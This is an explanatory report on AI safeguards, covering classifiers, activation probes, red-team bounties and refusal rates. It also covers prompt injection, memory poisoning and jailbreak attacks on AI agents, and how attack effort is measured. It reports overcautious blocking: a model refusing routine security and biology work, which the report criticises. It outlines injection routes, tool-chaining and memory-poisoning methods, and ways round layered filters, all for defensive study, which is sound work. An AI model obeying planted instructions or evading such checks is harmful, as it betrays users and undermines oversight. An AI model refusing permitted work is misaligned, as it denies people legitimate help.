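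Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often as before. Removing a layer improved the defence because neither of the old classifiers could compare the answer with the request.

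The comparison is imperfect because the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. But Anthropic reused its standard input classifier without special training for the new job, which suggests that much of the improvement came from seeing both sides of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether also keeping the old output classifier would have helped further.

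### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a two-stage version in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a stronger one. The small classifier can flag exchanges liberally because a flag triggers a second check instead of blocking the user.

An attack succeeds here if either stage misses it, so the opening calculation, which assumed that an attack had to get past all three safeguards, doesn't apply. The stronger classifier receives only the exchanges that the small one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the small one misses. If the small classifier misses 2% of attacks and the stronger one misses 5% of those it receives, the whole system misses 6.9%, which is more than either stage misses alone. The second stage is useful because it clears harmless exchanges that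 the first flagged by mistake. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own red-team records.

Together, the two stages, newer classifier models and more efficient software cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. Splitting the work into stages accounts for only part of the saving, because the new second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as the exchange classifier. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic.

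### Reading the model's activations

A language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. It normally uses them once and discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Both w and b are learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b to get a score, z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. Anthropic's probe takes activations from every layer of the neural network, because versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

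A single word can produce a misleadingly high score. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

average score = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the novel assistant recommends a cookbook and jokes that it contains no murderers. The word "murderers" might score 8 while the fifteen tokens before it each score −2. A score of 8 alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all sixteen tokens is about −1.4, which means a probability of about 20%. If sixteen tokens in a row scored 2, the probability would be 88%, so the probe can still detect a steady signal. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

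Training the probe raises another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same description of a village, but only one might go on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though the opening doesn't reveal the murderer. Anthropic instead weights each position in proportion to e raised to its average score. Positions with low scores then have almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a large one. This suits a system that checks answers as the model writes them, where one flag blocks everything that follows. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both worked best.

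The probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. It would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train any classifier. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

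Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe and the Haiku classifier share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious, and the Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to the other ordinary classifier's than to the probe's. They had trained all the detectors on similar data, so the difference probably comes from what each one takes as input.

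Lower correlation does not mean the layers are independent, and these were old attacks that nobody had revised to beat the probe. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder to manipulate than the model's written answer. This may be true, but *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that defeated monitors that read activations.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. About 500 in every million exchanges end in a refusal.

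### What red-teamers found

Anthropic had people attack each design in paid bounties similar to its 2025 campaign, this time with eight questions about weapons. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Running cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
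|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours and did not yield answers to all eight questions.

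The older design clearly did worst, but with counts of five, two and one, luck could easily explain the order of the other three. The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and marking rubrics to practise on, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. The practice material and larger rewards should have helped testers find vulnerabilities, but the new questions may have been harder.

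No bounty participant got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. More than half a million queries from bounty participants had therefore failed to reveal a weakness that better-equipped people could find. The paper reports no similar expert result for the final system, so the single vulnerability found in that system also reflects only what bounty participants found. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute published the automated search that had got past one of Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

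Fable 5 uses a probe and a classifier in the same way to block cyber misuse, with similar results. In an automated test by Anthropic, an AI attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that even Opus 4.6 could usually complete, so lack of ability doesn't explain Fable 5's low figure.

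The UK Institute's testers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The Institute warns against comparing these times with its results on other systems, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

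The 100,000 attempts in the public bounty for Fable 5 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they could not run highly automated attacks because they had no API access, which lets software send requests directly. In a smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions produced a successful jailbreak.

A block can also come too late to prevent all the harm. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model could have done some useful work by then.

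### Testing layers built from open models

Outsiders can't test each layer of Anthropic's safeguards separately, so McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, built their own layered defence from freely available models. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, tried six models as the filters, and attacked each version with three existing jailbreak methods. To compare the filters fairly, they set each version to refuse 15% of harmless requests.

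Most of the filters designed for this job did badly. Several did even worse on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, than on a broader set that included many ambiguous questions. Google's ShieldGemma was the best of the specialised filters, but it did worse than Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that McKenzie and colleagues had given only instructions and a few examples. With Gemma 2 as the filter, none of the three methods got any successful answers on ClearHarm. ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2 with extra training as a filter, so specialised training doesn't guarantee a better filter.

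An attack designed for layered defences then succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests against the same Gemma 2 filters, so the earlier 0% success rate reflected the limits of the existing attacks as much as the strength of the defence.

The 71% figure doesn't transfer directly to commercial systems. FAR.AI's *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) notes that its filters were probably much smaller than those in commercial use and lacked the extensive training data behind Anthropic's classifiers. But the test favoured the defenders in one way, because its filters refused about one harmless request in seven, more than most companies could tolerate. McKenzie and colleagues also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately.

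McKenzie and colleagues mainly advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request. A refusal should look the same whether it comes from a filter or from the model, which the developer can achieve by having the model write both. Response times can also reveal the layer, because a request that the input filter blocks gets a faster reply. They therefore suggest running every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it. The extra computation should be modest if the system blocks only a small share of its traffic.

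They also advise developers to keep their filter models private and to base them on private data or an unreleased model. If a company releases a closely related model, or sells access to the filter as a separate service, attackers can practise on that without using the main product.

The first piece of advice is difficult to follow because customers have a legitimate interest in knowing what happened to their requests. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against helping to develop rival AI models. After criticism, Anthropic made it visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). When a block is visible, an honest programmer can see why the answer was poor, but an attacker can also see that the classifier flagged the request. The developer might still withhold which classifier fired and how close the request came to passing, since those details would help an attacker more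 than a programmer.

### What strictness costs

According to Anthropic's announcement, the final system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, down 87% from 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. In a service with a million requests a day, this would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

The comparison makes the new design look better than it is. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final system refused about a third less. The final system also refused more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage version. Its clearest advantage over those two is that it costs less to run.

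Developers partly choose a system's refusal rate by setting a threshold for how suspicious an exchange must look before the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. For their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer than using a different level for each design, though the classifiers still refused different shares of real traffic.

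The average also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are distributed. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of scientific questions were refused.

Computing cost also limits how strict a defence can be, because a developer has to run the first check on every exchange. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, which gives a developer much less reason to save money by checking only some users or conversations.

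### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting many more false positives.

The novel assistant could use the same idea. Its developer might block every question about the last three chapters, although only the murderer's name is secret. A customer who gets slightly past the filter might then learn only a harmless detail, such as what the detective ate for lunch in the final chapter. She would have found a jailbreak but would still be some way from learning the murderer's name.

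Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, to reduce the chance of missing more harmful requests. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and writing secure code.

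Early users found the margin wider than this. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported that Anthropic's early data showed blocks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Like the figure of 0.05% of requests, this average is a poor guide to how often the classifiers block people whose work is most likely to trigger them.

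The margin can also grow after an attack. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had only exposed routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Programmers therefore had more harmless requests flagged in order to block something Anthropic did not consider dangerous, although the classifier may also stop related attacks that are dangerous.

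Biology had the widest margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, so a false positive often means a worse answer rather than none.

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these biology blocks by about 85%. It rewrote the rules that define harmless and dangerous requests, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Simply raising the threshold would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones, but a classifier that distinguishes them better can allow more harmless requests without necessarily missing more attacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally blocks dangerous requests,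 but the announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the change.

The August update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Even a better classifier can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapon-maker who asks the same question, so Anthropic has started a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards. For these users, an identity check partly replaces strict classifiers, so protection depends more on keeping impostors out.

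## What changes when the system can use tools and remember?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are functions for jobs such as reading email, searching the web, editing files or making payments. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes from one session to the next. Each tool that brings in outside text gives an attacker another way to reach the model, and a successful attack can do more damage if the agent also has tools that can change things.

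The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Jailbreaks, like those the UK Institute's testers used on GPT-5.6, come from the user. In a prompt injection, a third party supplies the text, the agent that reads it acts with the user's permissions, and the user is the victim.

This makes several of the safeguards described so far much less useful. Identity checks and bans would apply to the user, who is the victim. Refusal training may not help either, because the planted instruction can ask for something ordinary, such as deleting a file, that is wrong only because the user didn't want it.

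Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, trace the problem to how language models take in text. A model receives the user's request, the web page and its own stored notes as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. It has to infer from wording and context whether a sentence in an email is an instruction to follow or information to report. Mistakes can be harmful in a browser, where, as Anthropic points out, an agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

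### One email, step by step

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks her assistant whether she has any urgent emails. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, she gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

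Several defences could stop an instruction planted in an email. A spam filter might keep the message out of the inbox. If it arrives, a classifier can scan the text before the model reads it. But the classifier can't remove every instruction, because ordinary emails are full of them ("please reply by Friday"). Developers also try to train the model to ignore instructions from strangers, so it may ignore a planted instruction that the classifier misses.

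If the model is fooled, it still has to call the tool that marks emails as read. The user only asked a question, so a developer could give the assistant read-only access for this task, and the call would fail. The developer could also require the user to confirm every change, though people who see many confirmation requests may stop reading them. Neither measure prevents the other half of the attack, leaving an email out of the summary, because that requires no tool.

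Someone then has to notice what the agent did. Its log would show that it had marked the email as read, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice. Most users see only the final answer, which the attacker has arranged to look normal.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the largest early test of such attacks, a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK Institute's sponsorship. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, a medical clerk's assistant had to avoid revealing patients' records to other patients. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges marked the attacks, and government experts handled appeals.

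Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour it faced. The competition covered direct attacks, in which participants chatted with the agent, and indirect attacks, in which they planted text for it to read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates are per user session, which presumably often included several attempts, so they are higher than the 3.4%.

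Indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories where participants used both direct and indirect attacks, so the mix of categories doesn't explain the gap, though the individual tasks may still have differed in difficulty. A plausible explanation for the gap is that developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users and much less time training them to ignore bad instructions in documents.

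The organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one product and use it on another. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The organisers also selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark. With one attack per behaviour, models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. These results show what someone could do with attacks that experts had already found, not that a beginner would need only ten tries.

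More capable models were only slightly more robust. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. Extra reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

### Attacks that the user can't see

Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up competition on indirect injection. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a company's choice of model could make a large difference. A model's ability again had little to do with how often attacks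 on it succeeded.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, growth should have slowed.

The attackers had some unrealistic advantages. They could see the conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because a better-funded team might find attacks the participants missed. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns.

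### Do tools make jailbreaks easier?

Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, found that whether giving a model tools makes it easier to jailbreak depends on the attack. They tried three multi-turn jailbreaks on 200 harmful requests, with and without simulated tools.

| Attack | Success without tools | Success with tools | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
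| Crescendo | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Dou and Yang suggest that tool use makes Crescendo and X-Teaming less effective because both attacks rely on moving the conversation gradually towards the harmful request. Tool calls interrupt that progression with blocks of structured data, which also take up space in the model's limited context. ActorAttack depends less on an unbroken conversation because it plans its questions around a set of roles at the start, and tools may make its invented situation seem more concrete.

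The explanation is sensible, but Dou and Yang did not test it separately. The evidence for the two falls is much stronger than the evidence for the rise. With tools, ActorAttack succeeded on 42 requests where it had failed without them, and failed on 32 where it had succeeded. If tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. All the results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, so stronger agents might behave differently.

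Tools help attackers more when the attack is built from tool calls. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool chaining, which splits a harmful job into actions that each look harmless, like the divided tasks discussed earlier. Tool chaining succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 27.2% for gradually persuading the model to do the whole job. The chaining attack could run for up to 20 turns and the persuasion attack for up to seven, which may account for some of the difference.

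Jiang and colleagues compared a well-known single injection with a series of connected ones. Against GPT-5.1, the success rate was about 2% for the single injection and 21.5% for the series. Neither succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The series was adaptive, while the single injection was a fixed message from 2024, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from extra turns and how much from better wording.

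### Instructions that wait in memory

The marketing email could do more lasting harm if it got the assistant to record that its user doesn't want to hear about contracts. The assistant might then apply this false preference for months, even if she had deleted the email. This is called memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles invoices. A planted instruction might make an agent without memory leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might forward every later invoice to the attacker.

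Dash and colleagues describe four ways for outside text to get into an agent's memory:

- The text directly tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent has a general rule to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long session to save space, and the summary includes the planted text.
- The agent turns a finished job into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

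These routes were tested on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model gpt-oss-120b. The planted instruction entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once there, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. With the attack types weighted equally, about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes both entered memory and affected a later session.

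The underlying model was the same, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads memory only when the agent searches for it. These features make Hermes better at remembering a user's wishes but also easier to poison.

Filters built to catch prompt injections are a poor defence against memory poisoning. The best of the four filters Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of poisoning attempts that contained an obvious command or repeated their message, but only 42.5% of those written as plain information. An email stating that "the legal team now handles all contract deadlines" contains no command and might be true. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend, but did not test, controls that apply when the agent saves something, such as narrower rules on what it may store and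 a record of where each note came from. An assistant could then treat a preference from its user differently from one from a stranger's email.

Yang and colleagues tracked poisoned notes for longer. They planted one instruction in a tool's output, then had the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in new sessions. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, and another model improved the instruction for each system by trial and error. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

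| Memory system | In the first session | In at least one later session | In a later session, when memory already held about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 45% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 13% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of these failures. Graphiti would have looked nearly safe because the attack's immediate success rate was 4%, but the attack later worked in 30% of runs.

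The last column is probably closer to what someone who has used an assistant for months would see. Older notes compete with the poisoned one, so the agent retrieves it less often. These runs also mixed tasks from different areas, which weakened the attack. Memora, the worst-affected system, misbehaved on only about 5% of later tasks, but each run included many tasks, so 45% of runs were affected.

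When an agent follows a poisoned note, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can prompt the same action again. Deleting the original note therefore may not remove the attack.

A model that resists ordinary injection can still be vulnerable to memory poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% failure rate on both injection tests by Jiang and colleagues but failed 38.8% of their memory-poisoning tests. An injection detector lowered the memory-poisoning failure rate only to 32.7%. Repeating the user's actual request at every step lowered it to 8.1%, but barely helped GPT-4o.

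### What developers report

Anthropic provides the most detailed figures. According to VentureBeat, its system card for Opus 4.8 is unusual in giving separate prompt injection results for each setting in which the model works. For Opus 5, the newest result here, from July 2026, appears in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts, and never in 129 browser scenarios.

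Earlier models did much worse when attackers could keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. For Opus 4.6, the website SuperAlign quotes figures from Anthropic's system card that are even higher for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but zero for a restricted coding task.

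| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% | SuperAlign |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | SuperAlign |
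| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% | SuperAlign |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, newer general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Only the last two rows allow a fair comparison between models, because the other tests used different attacks and settings. Those two rows suggest progress, but the test may be fairly easy for a new model. According to TechFeed, it uses a stock of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which is closer to a fixed list than to an attacker who studies Opus 5 and revises each attempt. Even zero failures in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

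Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, the share of individual attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. The share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Anthropic's Boris Cherny says the rate falls to roughly zero when the company combines Opus 5's training with injection probes and Auto Mode, a feature of its programming assistant Claude Code. That claim applies to Anthropic's own product with all of these defences, and another company that builds an agent on Opus 5 may not have them all. OpenAI is less optimistic about the general problem, and said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully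 solved.

### Testing agents while people use them

An agent's security can change whenever its developer updates the model, adds a tool or rewrites its instructions, so old test results soon become unreliable. Gray Swan now repeats its injection competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model developed by Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for injections against agent products as customers use them.

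*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that tries to learn why an attack works. It writes down a hypothesis about a weakness and what would disprove it. It then designs an attack, runs it in an isolated copy of the agent and checks whether the agent failed for the predicted reason. It keeps an explanation only after several tests confirm it. In one case, it found that a coding agent would make six routine edits that together removed a security check, although no single edit looked dangerous.

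If a stored attack fails after an update, the developer may not know whether the weakness is gone or the attack's wording no longer works. Repeated testing should be more useful if each stored attack includes an explanation of the condition it needs to succeed, because the developer can then check whether that condition still holds.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With one attempt at each new task, it succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. But replaying the attacks published with the three benchmarks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, so the gain over doing no search was only about ten points. They ran both products with open models from Chinese developers instead of Claude or GPT, so these are not the failure rates ordinary customers would see.

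Success during the search did not reliably predict success on new tasks. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that reviews the explanations, the search succeeded almost as often (72.5% instead of 74.0%), but success on new tasks fell by nearly 18 percentage points. A developer who judges an automated red team by how many attacks it finds could therefore miss a large drop in its usefulness.

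Fixing the conditions that the explanations identified also lowered attack success on one benchmark by 41 points, about 14 points more than the best general-purpose defence did. If the starting success rates were those in the main experiment, roughly a third of attacks would still work. Searching for new attacks against the repaired agents would be a harder test of the repairs.

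## How should attack effort and robustness be measured?

Strong injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. A company could truthfully publish either number. Other testers report hours, queries or dollars, and the same systems can rank differently depending on the measure.

| Measure | What it counts | What can distort it |
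|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successes divided by attempts | Careless attempts lower it |
| Success within k attempts | Share of targets broken after up to k tries each | The choice of k |
| Share of targets ever broken | Targets broken with no limit on tries | It ignores effort |
| Expert hours | Working time until a jailbreak | Skill, luck and inside information |
| Queries | Requests sent until a jailbreak | Automation makes queries cheap |
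| Money | Cost of finding a jailbreak | It often omits labour and accounts |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Serious flaws found, relative to queries sent | Small counts and wasted queries |

Success per attempt helps compare two versions of a system under the same attacks, but it doesn't show whether a persistent attacker will get through. The share of targets ever broken, where a target is a whole model or a single forbidden request, does show that, but it doesn't account for effort. The UK Institute had broken every model it tried by December 2025, so on this measure a model that took ten minutes to break counts the same as one that took seven hours.

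### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the novel assistant reveals an ending on 1% of attempts, a customer has about a 10% chance of learning it within ten attempts, 50% within 69, and 63% within a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, so this formula can be badly wrong. From the 4.7% rate on Opus 4.5, it predicts 38% success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

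The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose the assistant guards the endings of a hundred novels, and 1% of all attempts to extract them succeed. If every novel leaks on 1% of attempts, a customer who tries each one a hundred times will learn about 63 endings. But if one novel always leaks and the others never do, she will learn only one, however many times she tries. When difficulty varies like this and nothing else changes, the formula overestimates success over many attempts.

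Learning has the opposite effect, because a customer who reads each refusal may have a better chance on her fiftieth attempt than on her first. If she then finds a universal jailbreak, nearly all her later attempts will succeed, until bans and patches reduce her chances again. These effects won't cancel out, so testers should run the repeated attempts and report the success rate at several values of k, instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

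Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four models, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### What zero successes show

Timm and colleagues ran this baseline for the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. The leaderboard's main results come from the 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques described earlier. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated a cost above $14,200 for those models.

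A result of zero limits how high the true rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. If a fraction p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 independent random trials would find none with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if 1,000 trials find none, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For any large number of trials n, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

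The limit applies only to what is counted, which here is a combination of techniques, not a single prompt. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas, and kept it for an area only if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and finally on all 72 in that area. A combination had to work on at least three-quarters of the 72 to count as a universal jailbreak. One that got three answers out of eight therefore counts as a failure, although an attacker who wanted one of those three answers would have succeeded.

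In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, a rate of 0.3% would mean over 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The random test alone does not rule out a number that large, though there is no particular reason to think so many exist.

The rule of three doesn't apply to the 500 expert combinations, because one experienced red-teamer picked them by hand. They may still be more persuasive evidence than the random combinations. They were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. Since the expert's choices worked so well on those two models and found nothing on the other two, the other two must have had much better safeguards.

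The two models also seem to have stopped requests at different stages. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's interface rejected all of them before the model could answer. GPT-5.6's interface rejected most biology and cyber requests but few about chemical weapons, so the model itself had to refuse most of those. Both models score zero on the leaderboard, but a new attack that only fools filters might work on one and not the other.

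### What does $58 buy?

The $58 is the money spent on testing Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A jailbreak counted as universal even if it worked in only one area, and no combination was universal for biology on Grok. The full results therefore don't support FAR.AI's claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area tested.

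Timm and colleagues also calculate a more careful price for each area. Their attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests and spends money on a longer test of about 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. The cost is roughly:

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose one combination in ten passes the short test. The attacker sends eight queries for every combination and the remaining 95 of the 103 only for those that pass, an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. If one combination in a hundred is universal, she needs about 1,750 queries, which cost $87.50 at five cents each.

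The last factor raises the measured effort when the successful combinations are nearly the same. Ten jailbreaks in which the attacker poses as a librarian amount to one idea, and an attacker searching at random is less likely to find that idea than one of ten different ones.

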